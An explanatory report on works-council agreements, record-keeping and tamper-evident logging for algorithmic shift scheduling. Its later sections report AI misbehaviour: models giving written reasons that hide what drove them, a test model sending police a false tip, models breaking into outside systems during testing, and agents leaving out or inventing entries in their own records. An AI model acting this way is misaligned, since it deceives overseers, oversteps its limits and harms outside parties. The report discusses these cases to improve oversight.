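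The agreement includes a break between the pilot and regular use, when the two sides evaluate the system and negotiate again. In principle, the council could demand that the system be removed. Bargmann doubts that a conciliation committee would order this for such a large system, so the council is more likely to win new terms. The evaluation will also have to cover whether recruiters really make the decisions. Giovanni Suriano, who chairs the council's IT committee, warns that recruiters are running the old and new systems side by side and may accept suggestions unchecked because they are short of time.

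Equitable Growth reports that under Telekom's newer agreement on shift planning, from 2024, employees choose their shifts and the software then builds the best rota it can from those choices. The warehouse could buy similar technology and still rank its pickers by score, so the rule in the agreement matters more than the type of software.

### Why some councils win more

Telekom's council has its own IT committee and two staff units to support it, so an average council can't expect the same results. *Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026), published in *Work and Occupations*, compares works council initiatives on AI in three German information and communications technology companies to find out under what conditions such initiatives influence the choice and use of AI tools. All three councils have the same statutory rights, so the law alone can't explain any differences between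 them. But three companies from one industry can't show how common a pattern is, and their councils probably include more people who understand software than a warehouse's would.

Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025) studied a much wider range of countries in *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, a working paper for the International Labour Organization. Their German cases included Telekom and IBM. They found that talks tend to be more effective where employers can't easily move work beyond the reach of agreements, workers have strong collective representation, and unions pursue solidarity across different groups of workers.

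Bargmann describes how an international company can avoid agreeing to special rules with its German works council. The company tests its software abroad, declares the test a success and introduces the system worldwide, then tells the council that special rules are no longer feasible. An agreement can reduce this risk by requiring talks before any pilot that could lead to use in Germany, wherever the pilot takes place.

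### The algorithm commission at Just Eat in Spain

Spanish law gives workers' representatives a right to know the rules behind algorithms, and an agreement at the food-delivery company Just Eat created a body to receive this information. The company reached the agreement in December 2021 with three federations of two Spanish unions, UGT and CCOO. The text is in SIMA-FSP's *Acta de acuerdo* (2021), from Spain's labour mediation service.

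The "algorithm commission" has two members from each side. The company must give it the parameters, data, rules and instructions behind systems that affect working conditions or jobs. For riders, this includes how the software uses the type of contract, contracted hours, preferred times and previous days off. The company must also report substantial changes. The workers' members can ask the person who supervises the algorithm to appear before them, which may be more useful than another document because they can ask why two riders with the same preferences got different shifts.

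The company can withhold information that the law protects, which may include trade secrets. The article sets no timetable for meetings and gives the commission no vote on the algorithm, so the commission can receive information but cannot block a change. The agreement does prohibit the software from taking sex or nationality into account, and it prohibits the company from using a worker's conversations with a chatbot to punish anyone.

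The two sides were supposed to set up the commission within 90 days. But the company had no elected representatives when the unions signed, and in 2024 Molina and colleagues reported that the agreement's implementation was still waiting for the elections to finish. Just Eat (2025) announced in January that the agreement had been renewed until the end of the year, covering more than 2,500 riders, and highlighted pay, promotion and longer contract hours. The commission is a useful model for a clause, but its record so far offers little evidence of what such a body can achieve.

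### What American unions can obtain

American workers can't elect a works council with statutory rights, but the National Labor Relations Act requires most private employers whose workers have a union to bargain with it in good faith over wages, hours and other working conditions. Equitable Growth reports that unions have established, through decades of case law, a right to negotiate over technology that changes those conditions. That right should cover scheduling software that decides who works five days and who works three.

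The employer doesn't have to agree, however. If the talks reach a genuine deadlock, it can usually put its last offer into effect. It may not even have to negotiate if the management-rights clause in the existing contract clearly leaves such decisions to management. A union should therefore read that clause before it drafts proposals about algorithms.

The union can also request information it needs for bargaining or handling a grievance. In the warehouse, it could ask for the ranking rule, past rotas and the data behind a disputed score. Privacy can limit what the company must disclose. In *Detroit Edison* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a company could refuse to give a union employees' aptitude test scores without those employees' consent. The union could sensibly ask for anonymised scores for the whole workforce and, with the picker's signed consent, her own file.

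Contract clauses give more lasting protection. The Communications Workers of America (CWA) has agreements with telephone companies that protect workers from discipline for missing certain time targets and reserve monitoring mainly for training. Until 2028, the 2023 contract at the parcel company UPS bars new technology that would eliminate significant parts of the workforce. In Las Vegas, 2023 contracts for 40,000 hotel and casino workers strengthened their rights to advance notice, privacy and bargaining over technology.

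These examples come from an Equitable Growth publication co-written by Nell Geiser, the CWA's director of research, so they are well informed but likely to favour the unions. In the most instructive one, hotel housekeepers lost control over the order in which they cleaned rooms when an app began to set it. They won it back through an analysis of the app's data records. Without a union, they might have had nobody with a right to bargain over their complaint.

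### Model clauses for the shift scheduler

The invented warehouse could begin with a short agreement like this:

1. **Purpose.** The employer uses the scheduler only to plan and offer weekly shifts, and does not use its data or output to discipline, transfer or dismiss anyone.
2. **Data.** The ranking uses only availability, contracted hours, training and the picking score. The score leaves out sickness, leave, lawful strikes and time when equipment was not working.
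3. **Human decision.** Nobody loses more than one shift from one week to the next unless a supervisor has checked the data, heard the worker and written down the reason.
4. **Records.** The employer keeps a record of every ranking for 24 months, and two members of the works council can read these records at any time.
5. **Committee.** Two members from each side meet monthly, and within five working days if either side asks. They can question whoever configures the scheduler.
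6. **Changes.** The employer gives 30 days' notice of any update or setting that could change who gets which shift. It runs the last eight weeks' data through the old and new rules and shows the committee the difference. The new rule takes effect only when the council agrees or a ruling replaces its agreement.
7. **Fallback.** If the old rule is no longer available, the employer offers shifts in rotation until the dispute is over.
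8. **End.** Permission to rank pickers by score ends after 12 months unless both sides renew it. The limits on existing data apply until the employer has deleted them.

Suppose the supplier announces version 4.3, which also ranks pickers by how often they have accepted extra shifts at short notice, and describes this as a better measure of reliability. An agreement that required talks only about new products or new data collection would not cover this update, because the product is the same and the warehouse already stores pickers' answers to these requests. Clause 2 does cover it, because those answers aren't on the list. Clause 6 would apply even if the supplier had only changed the weight of the picking score.

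In this invented case, the comparison shows the council that 14 of the 61 pickers would have lost at least one shift under the new rule. Nine of the 14 work part-time, although only 22 of the 61 do. Some of the nine care for children or have second jobs and can't come in at two hours' notice. The council might accept the new measure for offering extra shifts but refuse it for the regular rota.

The update also reveals two faults in the draft. Version 4.3 contains a security fix, which the employer shouldn't have to delay for 30 days. Clause 6 therefore needs an exception for urgent fixes that the employer can install without the new ranking rule. If the supplier can't separate the two, clause 7 applies and the warehouse has to rotate its shifts, so the employer has good reason to demand separate updates in its next contract.

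The other fault is harder to repair, because old data show only how the new rule would have affected pickers who didn't know about it. Once pickers know that refusing an extra shift lowers their rank, some will come in when they are tired or ill. If the council accepts any version of the rule, clause 6 should require a second comparison after three months of real use and let either side return to the old rule while they discuss the results.

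## What a record of an automated decision must contain

The model agreement for the warehouse requires the employer to keep a record of every ranking for 24 months, but it doesn't specify what the record must contain. Management could comply by saving 61 names in order, and the picker who lost two shifts would learn only that she ranked 47th. The agreement needs to list the fields each record must include. The easiest way to choose them is to start from the questions that she, her works council or an inspector will ask.

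### From questions to fields

A record must show what the system decided and about whom. It needs a worker number, the time, the type of decision (under the same name as in the inventory), the result, and what the worker had before. Three shifts a week is normal for many part-timers, so a reviewer can only recognise a loss and look into it if the record also shows that the worker had five a week for the previous eight weeks.

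The record also has to include a copy of the data the software used, as they stood at the time of the decision. A link to the attendance database is not enough. If the personnel department corrected an entry on Wednesday, the link would no longer show the data used for Sunday's decision.

Rankings are harder to record, because the picker's shifts depended on sixty other people's scores as well as her own. One solution is to save the whole ranking in a shared file for each run of the scheduler, with code numbers instead of names, and to keep a short record for each of the 61 workers that refers to that file.

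The record needs the settings as well as the version number to identify the rule, because management can change the target without creating a new version. It should also show who last changed the settings and when.

Employers tend to document human involvement badly. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says teams assume that an organisational chart proves oversight. It asks them instead to name the reviewer and record that person's authority to decide, what triggers intervention and how problems are escalated. For a single decision, the record should also show what the reviewer saw and did, and how long the review took. Timing is imperfect evidence, since the reviewer may have studied a printout first or left the screen open while away.

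The last group of fields covers what happened after the decision, such as the message to the worker, the effect on her pay and any correction. These entries arrive days or weeks later, so the system should add them with their own dates and leave the original record unchanged.

### The picker's record

For the invented warehouse, the full record might look like this:

| Question | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
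| What did the system decide, and about whom? | Worker | Picker 4471 (the personnel department holds the name) |
| | Decision type and time | Order of weekly shift offers; Sunday 13 September 2026, 22:03 |
| | Result | Three shifts for 21–27 September; five in each of the previous eight weeks |
| On what data? | Availability and contract | Available five days; 24 hours guaranteed |
| | Training | Complete for all zones |
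| | Items scanned per eight-hour shift, 7–11 September | 832, 740, 824, 776, 840 |
| | Known data the software left out | Conveyor stopped on Tuesday 8 September, 10:05–11:05 |
| | Picking score | 80; 100 the week before |
| By which version and settings? | Software | Scheduler 4.2, in use since 1 June 2026 |
| | Scoring rule | 100 points, less 10 for each shift below target |
| | Settings | Target of 100 items an hour, set by the head of operations on 1 June; "leave out stoppages" switched off, the supplier's default |
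| | Comparison group | 61 pickers; position 47; full ranking in the file for this run |
| Who could intervene, and did they? | Reviewer and powers | Shift supervisor; may change single lines |
| | What the reviewer saw | Names, scores and shifts |
| | Action | Opened the rota on 14 September at 08:11:20; approved all 61 lines at 08:12:24; no changes |
| What happened next? | Message to the worker | App notice on 14 September at 09:00; no reason given |
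| | Effect | 16 hours and 240 euros less than the week before |
| | Later events | Picker asked for a review on 16 September; still open |

Anyone can check this score with a calculator. On Tuesday she scanned 740 items in eight hours, or 92.5 an hour, which is below the target. But the conveyor was stopped for one of those hours, and over the other seven she averaged almost 106 an hour. Thursday's rate of 97 did miss the target. If the software had excluded the stopped hour, her score would have been 90.

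The supervisor was unlikely to notice, because the screen didn't show scans or stoppages, and 64 seconds for 61 lines allowed about one second per picker. The cause was a setting that nobody at the warehouse had chosen.

The line about the conveyor is the most useful in the record, and the only one containing information the software did not use. It describes a machine, so it adds no surveillance of the picker. An engineer deciding alone which fields to include might well have omitted this line, which a picker would probably have asked for first.

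### What a log, a record and a stored state can prove

Employers can keep evidence of very different strength about the same rota.

| Evidence | What it holds | What it proves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event log | The times when the score ran, the rota appeared and the supervisor approved it | These events happened, in this order, under these user accounts | Very little; most software already writes one |
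| Explainable record | The fields above | Which data and which rule led to the result | Design work, the supplier's cooperation and more personal data on file |
| Re-runnable state | A working copy of version 4.2, its settings and the inputs for all 61 pickers | The same inputs give the same rota; a changed input gives a different one, or doesn't | Upkeep of old software, licences and storage of colleagues' data |

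In a dispute, an event log alone may help the employer more than the worker, because it shows that a supervisor approved the rota but not what the supervisor knew.

The picker can use the explainable record to work out that her corrected score would be 90. The record can't show whether a 90 would have restored her two shifts, because the stoppage probably lowered her colleagues' scores too. To find out, someone would have to correct everyone's rate for Tuesday and run the scheduler again. Even a perfect rerun can't recover missing data, so if her scanner missed 40 items on Thursday, they would still be uncounted.

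A system that learns from data is harder to preserve, because the employer or supplier also has to keep the trained model and a record of how it was made. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends giving each dataset and training run its own identifier, so that someone can later reconstruct how a model was made.

Keeping a re-runnable state takes less storage than it might seem, since one copy of each version of the system serves every decision made while that version was in use. A reasonable employer might keep only event logs for automatic shift swaps, explainable records for anything that affects hours or pay, and a re-runnable state for rankings and dismissals.

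### How much space the records need

The weekly rota produces 61 records. At 2 kilobytes each, about a page of plain text, a year of records takes up just over 6 megabytes, about the size of one or two photographs.

Software that directs people minute by minute produces far more records. If it gives 1,000 workers 240 assignments each a day, one every two minutes over an eight-hour shift, it produces 240,000 records, or 480 megabytes, a day. That adds up to about 62 gigabytes over 130 working days, roughly six months, and about 500 gigabytes over four years, which an ordinary laptop can hold.

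Lack of storage space is therefore seldom a good reason for an employer to overwrite its scores every week. But someone has to build the logging, secure the logs and make them searchable, and the draft of an international logging standard acknowledges that logging can slow the system down.

### What EU law requires employers and suppliers to log

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. For software that manages workers, this duty starts on 2 December 2027. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring once the system is on the market, and allow the employer to monitor how the system runs. Article 12 does not require the logs to help explain a decision, such as the loss of a shift, to the affected worker.

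Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the data that led to a match and the people who verified it. The Act is much less specific about which events a scheduler must log. A log of start times and error codes might be enough for an engineer but contain almost nothing about the picker.

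Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep these logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) requires the same of the employer. Each has to keep only the logs under its own control, and data protection law can require a different period. If the scheduler runs on the supplier's servers, the employer may have no logs to keep, and the works council, which deals with the employer, may have nobody to ask for them. The employer can prevent this by including a right to copies in the purchase contract.

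### Unfinished standards

Two technical standards are meant to turn Article 12 into instructions for engineers. The international standard is ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, is part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). It builds on the international standard and connects it to the AI Act. Companies that follow a European standard can be presumed to comply with the Act only after the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to that standard.

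*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international text had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. In October the Commission announced the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI, but it covers quality management, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026). A standards catalogue gives June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970, which would leave suppliers less than six months before the duty begins.

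The international ISO/IEC draft that national bodies voted on last winter is broad enough for workplace use. It allows for entries on inputs, outputs, decisions and human overrides, and it mentions redress for users as one possible aim of logging. Its required contents are more technical. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German association of electrical engineers, they are mainly error codes, failed operations and recovery steps, with time stamps and, where privacy permits, user numbers. The picker's rota contained no error in this sense, because the software followed its settings exactly.

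The draft also says that developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is running. This is a good reason to review the fields with the works council a few months after launch, when workers have begun to ask questions that can't be answered from the records. In the technical documentation, the supplier must explain and justify its criteria for choosing which events to log, so the council could start by asking for that explanation.

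### California's four years, and the deadlines for claims

Since 1 October 2025, California employers have had to keep employment records, including automated-decision data, for at least four years (California Civil Rights Department, 2025). According to the law firm Proskauer (2025), automated-decision data covers data about individual applicants and employees and data that reflect employment decisions or their outcomes. The previous standard was two years, and hiring firms acting for an employer must also keep the data, according to J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher.

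The rule is part of anti-discrimination law and applies whether or not a system is "high-risk". It seems to cover the picking score even if the scheduler only sorts names. But a duty to keep data is narrower than a duty to create a useful record. If the software never records that a conveyor stopped, keeping its data for four years won't show the stoppage.

Whether a retention period is long enough depends on how long workers have to bring a claim. The ordinary limits, leaving out many exceptions, compare with the AI Act's six months as follows:

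| Claim | Ordinary time limit | Does a six-month log last long enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, dismissal | Three weeks after written notice | Yes, for recent events |
| Germany, discrimination | Two months to claim in writing, then three months to sue | Barely |
| Germany, unpaid wages | Three years from the end of the year, often less by contract | No |
| France, dismissal | 12 months | No |
| France, unpaid wages | Three years | No |
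| France, discrimination | Five years after it comes to light | No |
| California, discrimination | Three years to complain to the state, then one year to sue after its notice | No, but the four-year rule applies |

Logs can be deleted before a worker needs them even when the deadline to sue is short, as it is for dismissals in Germany. If a company there dismisses a picker in September because of low scores since January, she may sue within the three-week limit and still find that the January logs were deleted in July. The retention period for a record should therefore run from the last decision that relied on it. Once a dispute has begun, the employer should suspend deletion until the dispute ends, as California requires when an employer has notice of a complaint.

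Workers would depend less on how long records are kept if they received their own copy when the decision was made. NELP's *Federal Bill Would Level the Playing Field for Workers* describes a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2025 that would require this for app-based work. After each assignment, the worker would get an itemised receipt showing the customer's payment, the worker's pay, the time spent, and whether the platform had offered the job to someone else and for how much. A warehouse could send a similar receipt with each rota, showing the worker's score, the shifts below target and the resulting position. A receipt would also be a better notice than the message the picker got, which gave no reason.

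### Language models and agents

The picker's scheduler applies a fixed rule. Suppose the warehouse replaces it with an agent, a program built on a language model that plans its own steps and operates other software. The supervisor types, "Draft next week's rota and favour reliable people." The agent searches the personnel files and finds a note that the picker "left early twice". It requests her picking rate from the scoring software and passes a draft to a second agent, which checks staffing levels and sends the offers.

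To explain her three shifts, the employer now needs the supervisor's request and the standing instructions the agent received with it. The word "reliable" served as a selection criterion, though nobody had defined it or shown it to the works council. The record must also include the text of each document the agent retrieved, every call to another program and its reply, the exact model version, and each handover between agents. If each record takes up 50 kilobytes instead of 2, the 1,000 workers in the earlier calculation would generate about 12.5 terabytes in four years, which is harder to manage but still fits on a few hard drives.

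*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and versions are not enough, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and oversight that nobody exercises. In the warehouse, the log might show that the second agent sent the offers at 22:07, but not whether the supervisor had meant to let it do so without approval. The employer should also record what each person delegated to each agent and at what point a human had to agree.

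Rerunning a decision is much less conclusive when a language model made it, because the model can answer the same request differently each time. Many systems choose words partly at random, and answers can still vary when that randomness is turned off. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports sending one model the same request 1,000 times with the randomness turned off and getting 80 different answers. The paper traces the variation to the way servers group requests from different users, and shows that engineers can remove it, though the model then runs more slowly.

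Until suppliers do that, a single rerun proves little. A hundred reruns can show how often the picker would lose shifts on the same facts. If she loses them in 55 of the hundred, her result depended largely on chance, which is a good reason not to let that system allocate pay.

Rerunning a decision also requires access to the model that made it. Suppliers withdraw old models from their services, sometimes within a year or two, and the employer can't normally keep a copy unless the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are available to download. An employer that can't keep a copy should assume that it will never be able to repeat the decision, and keep a fuller explainable record.

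### Reasons that a model gives for its output

An agent's written reasons for its actions may omit what influenced them, so a record that stores only those reasons may not explain the decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

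*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example from arithmetic, tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the standard school method of carrying the one.

The concern remains with later models. Upstox's *Claude AI model showed signs of covert sabotage* (2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 did part of its decision-making outside its visible reasoning.

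The warehouse agent might give "lower picking rate this week" as its reason for moving the picker down when the actual cause was the note about leaving early. The employer should keep the stated reason, because it may have persuaded the supervisor, but record it as part of the agent's output. Running the request many times with the note and many times without it is a better test of the cause. If her shifts return when the note is removed, the note affected the decision, even if the agent gave a different reason.

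### A false police tip that sat in the logs

Complete records don't help if nobody reads them. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and carried out tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia had a police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's October report. The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

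The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), neither the police nor Anthropic knew of the tip until Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic made the incident public on 9 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

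Anthropic's logs were enough to establish the date, the instructions and the model's exact words, but the company's review of them failed to catch the behaviour. It has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

A similar case had occurred earlier on a larger scale. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic began the review after its competitor OpenAI disclosed a similar incident.

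An employer shouldn't expect problems to surface by themselves, especially in a warehouse, which has far fewer technical staff than an AI company. Reading 240,000 records at ten seconds each would take 83 people a full working day, so software has to pick out the few that deserve attention. It could flag a picker who loses more than one shift, a missed target on a day when equipment stopped, or a rota approved at a rate of one line a second. The picker's record would have triggered all three alerts on Monday morning, a week before her shorter week began. Somebody has to receive the alerts and have the authority to hold back the rota. Checking a random sample of records each month would help find problems that nobody thought to look for.

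### Fuller records and surveillance

The most serious objection to keeping these records is that they give employers a detailed history of every worker. Even a record that requires no new data keeps old data for longer. When the warehouse overwrites its scores, a bad week in September is gone by October. If it keeps them for four years, a manager who wants to get rid of the picker in 2029 can search for that week.

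Supervisors have a similar complaint. The entry showing that a 61-line rota was approved in 64 seconds protects the pickers by monitoring the person who approved it, who is usually an employee too. In Germany, the works council would have to agree to the recording system because it could be used to monitor behaviour, and the council could set conditions for its agreement.

A record should limit the personal information it stores. For example, it can show that a day did not count because of an approved absence without including the sick note. If the record contains something nobody would want to keep, such as a supervisor's remark about a worker's family, it is usually better to stop the software from using the remark, because deleting it only from the record would hide a bad input that still affects decisions.

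Giving people different access to the records can stop a manager in 2029 from browsing old ones. Supervisors don't need to browse them, and the agreement can prohibit using them for appraisal or discipline. Reviewers can open a named file when a worker makes a complaint. Anyone looking for patterns sees code numbers instead of names, and the key that links the two is kept elsewhere. Code numbers give limited protection in a group of 61, where colleagues may recognise the only picker who works Tuesdays and Saturdays, so the software should also log each time someone opens a file.

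Deletion dates limit the damage if those rules fail. The warehouse could delete individual scans after six months if nobody disputes them, and keep the daily totals, score and outcome until the relevant claims expire. A fixed, agreed schedule also protects the employer, because routine deletion looks much less suspicious than a file that disappears during a dispute.

These measures reduce the conflict but do not remove it. A worker trying to prove discrimination three years from now will need data that a colleague might want deleted today. The case for keeping records is stronger for decisions about pay, hours and dismissal, because without a record the employer's account is usually the only one left. A few months should be enough for records of minor decisions, such as which aisle a picker walks down next, unless those decisions later feed into a score.

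## How to show that records have not been altered or left out

The picker's record contains evidence against her employer, including the conveyor stoppage that the software ignored and the supervisor's 64-second approval. But the employer or its supplier holds the record and can probably edit it. After she complains, somebody could delete the line about the conveyor, or lower her score from 80 to 60 to make her loss of two shifts look justified. An update or a clumsy correction could also change the record without dishonest intent.

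Readers are unlikely to notice a careful change to a record. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered one passage in each of 115 records that AI agents had kept of their work. Three volunteers read each copy, altered or unaltered. A majority of the three recognised the change in 37% of the altered copies and wrongly suspected one in 10% of the unaltered ones.

Cryptography can make records tamper-evident, which means that a later change can be detected, though not prevented.

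### Chaining the records together

A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short number, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash however long the file is.

A hash chain links each record to the one before. If r(i) is record number i and H is the hash function, the chain value for that record is:

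h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

The first record uses an agreed starting value, h(0). Every chain value therefore depends on its own record and all the earlier ones.

A toy version is easy to check with a calculator. It starts from 0 and, for each new score, multiplies the previous value by 37, adds the score and keeps the last three digits. It is far too simple to be secure, but it breaks in the same way as a real chain. The table applies it to five of the picker's weekly scores.

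| Sunday | True score | Chain value | Score after tampering | Recomputed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 August | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 September | 100 | 800 | 100 | 800 |
| 13 September | 80 | 680 | 60 | 660 |
| 20 September | 90 | 250 | 90 | 510 |
| 27 September | 100 | 350 | 100 | 970 |

If someone changes only the third score, the check fails at the third record, because the stored chain value is still 680 but the new score gives 660. If they replace 680 with 660, the check fails at the fourth record instead. To hide the change, they have to replace the last three chain values.

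In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tested a hash chain that exposed all 2,000 alterations made to it, but acknowledges that someone who controls the storage could recompute the whole chain. At the recording speed Nakrani measured, rebuilding a chain of 100,000 records would take about four seconds, and the new chain would pass every check.

The employer therefore has to give a chain value to somebody else before any dispute begins. If the works council received the value 350 on 27 September, management can't later produce a chain that ends in 970. The value 800 from 6 September wouldn't help, because it doesn't depend on the third score.

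### One record among a million

To check a single record in a chain, the picker would need every record between her own and the lodged value, including her colleagues'. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that proving one event belongs to a chain of 80 million might take 800 megabytes of data, while their alternative needed about 3 kilobytes. They also assumed that the party writing the log could not be trusted, which suits a dispute between a worker and an employer.

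Their design builds on the Merkle tree. The software hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. Eight records give eight hashes, then four, two and one.

Suppose the picker's record is the third of the eight. The employer gives her the hash of record 4, the joint hash of records 1 and 2, and the joint hash of records 5 to 8. She hashes her own record, combines that hash with these three in order, and compares the result with the root that the council holds. If anyone has changed her record, the two won't match.

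Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. Proving one record among 1,048,576 (2²⁰) therefore takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The company that makes 240,000 assignments a day would need more than four days to fill a tree of that size. Six hashes are enough for the 61 pickers.

The council also needs to know that each new tree still contains the old records unchanged, which a consistency proof can show. Crosby and Wallach devised an efficient version, which they called an incremental proof. Certificate Transparency, a system that publicly logs the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites, uses much the same tree.

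*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives an example that also works for the warehouse. On Monday the tree holds four records, and the council receives its root. By Tuesday it holds seven. The employer sends the joint hash of the three new records, and the council combines it with Monday's root. If the result equals Tuesday's root, the first four records are unchanged, and the council has not had to read any of them. Other sizes take a few more hashes, such as four when the tree grows from three records to seven.

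### Lodging the root

The employer can email the root to the works council every day. The root is 64 characters long as text, and a year's roots take up less than 12 kilobytes in raw form. The employer should digitally sign each root, or management might later claim that the council invented it. The council should keep a copy outside the employer's network, perhaps at the union's office or on paper.

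A trusted timestamp adds independent evidence of the date. An outside service receives the root, adds the time and signs both, without seeing the records. Anchorify's *eIDAS Qualified Timestamps*, a vendor's guide, explains that a "qualified" timestamp carries a legal presumption under EU law, while anyone relying on an ordinary one has to prove it is reliable.

A similar presumption applies to qualified electronic ledgers. Under Better Regulation's *Article 45k Legal effects of electronic ledgers* (2024), their entries count as intact and in the right order unless someone proves otherwise. Better Regulation's *Article 45l Requirements for qualified electronic ledgers* (2024) requires a qualified trust service provider to run the ledger, so an employer can't get this presumption by chaining files on its own server. The presumption does not cover whether the picker's score was correct.

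Timestamps alone are not enough, because an employer could timestamp two versions of the same rota and later produce whichever is more convenient. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested ten such forks in a log. A hash chain and Merkle tree exposed none of them, since each version was internally consistent, but comparing the log with Merkle roots held outside the system exposed all ten. The works council and any inspector should therefore compare the roots they have received.

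Bindschaedler and colleagues stored their roots on a public blockchain, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. They consider this worthwhile mainly when the parties have not agreed on a neutral third party. An employer and a works council can name one in their agreement, so they have little need for a blockchain.

Records are unprotected until the next root is sent outside the workplace. The picker's ranking ran on Sunday night and the supervisor approved the rota on Monday morning, so sending a root after each step would protect both records sooner than sending one root at the end of Monday. Somebody also has to check the roots, because tampering with a log goes undetected if nobody examines it, as Crosby and Wallach point out. A small program on the union's computer could check the roots every night.

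### False entries and missing ones

A lodged root can't show that every decision has an entry, or that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the picker's scanner miscounts, the chain will preserve the wrong count.

Dai and colleagues modified an AI coding agent so that it left a reply out of its record in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14. The agent sealed each record with its own hash chain, and the chain passed its check all 28 times.

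A stronger seal wouldn't reveal a decision that was never logged, as Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. The same argument applies to warehouses. Suppose two warehouses have identical logs, each showing 20 shift cuts that a supervisor reviewed. In one, those were the only cuts. In the other, the scheduler made a twenty-first cut that nobody reviewed and that left no entry. The claim "a supervisor reviews every cut" is true only in the first warehouse, but the entries, signatures and roots are the same in both. Nobody who sees only the log can tell which warehouse it came from, so the log can't establish the claim.

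Disproving the claim takes much less evidence. One cut is enough if payroll confirms it and it is missing from a complete log of reviews. If the log has lost some entries, Zhao would call the case undecidable and report the lost entries as a separate failing. This seems fair to both sides, because a missing record doesn't prove that the review never happened, but the employer still has to answer for losing it.

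### Finding decisions that nobody recorded

The simplest precaution is to number the records. The log in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposed system for controlling AI agents, numbers its entries in order, and its check reports gaps separately from altered entries. Numbering works better if workers also receive the numbers. If the picker's rota notice carries number 1,205, the employer can't delete that record and renumber the rest without contradicting her notice. But numbering doesn't reveal decisions that never reached the recording software.

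The employer can close that gap by requiring a record before a decision takes effect. Certificate Transparency's designers similarly intend browsers eventually to refuse certificates that are missing from the logs. In the warehouse, payroll could reject any shift change without a record number. A supervisor who cut a shift by telephone would then have to explain it by payday. Recording decisions first need not cause a noticeable delay. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an agent's action and writing a tamper-evident record before the action ran.

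The rule needs an exception for emergencies. If a picker calls in sick at five in the morning while the recording system is down, the supervisor still has to find a replacement. The agreement could allow an entry within a day, clearly marked as late.

Comparing the log with other records is the best test of completeness, provided the check runs in both directions. If payroll shows that nine pickers worked fewer shifts than the week before, but the log has entries explaining only eight of the reductions, the ninth picker may have been ill or swapped a shift, or someone may have bypassed the system. Conversely, if the log shows that a supervisor restored a shift but payroll shows no pay for it, the correction may never have reached the worker.

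Zhao requires the second record to come from someone the party being examined does not control. Payroll only partly meets that condition because the same employer runs it, though workers see their payslips and would probably notice a false entry. Planned and final schedules, door records and time clocks can fill some gaps. A refused leave request or a shift the software never offered may leave no trace in any of these records, so the worker's own notes and screenshots may be the only other evidence.

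The second record also has to come from a source close to the event. In another experiment by Dai and colleagues, a program changed failed software tests to passes before the results reached either the AI model or the agent's record. An outside log of the messages to the model therefore showed the same false passes. A log of the test programs themselves revealed the changes in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide. The picker's council should likewise compare her score with the conveyor's own log, because another report from the scoring software would repeat any mistake.

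### Scores that a hash does not hide

Hashing a record doesn't necessarily keep it secret. If a file contains only the hash of the picker's score, and scores run from 1 to 100, anyone can hash all 100 numbers and see which one matches. Adding more details to the record helps little. With 61 pickers, 100 scores and zero to five shifts, there are 36,600 combinations, which a laptop can try in less than a second.

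This is a practical problem with Merkle proofs because the proof for record 3 includes the hash of record 4. The picker could work out her colleague's score while checking her own.

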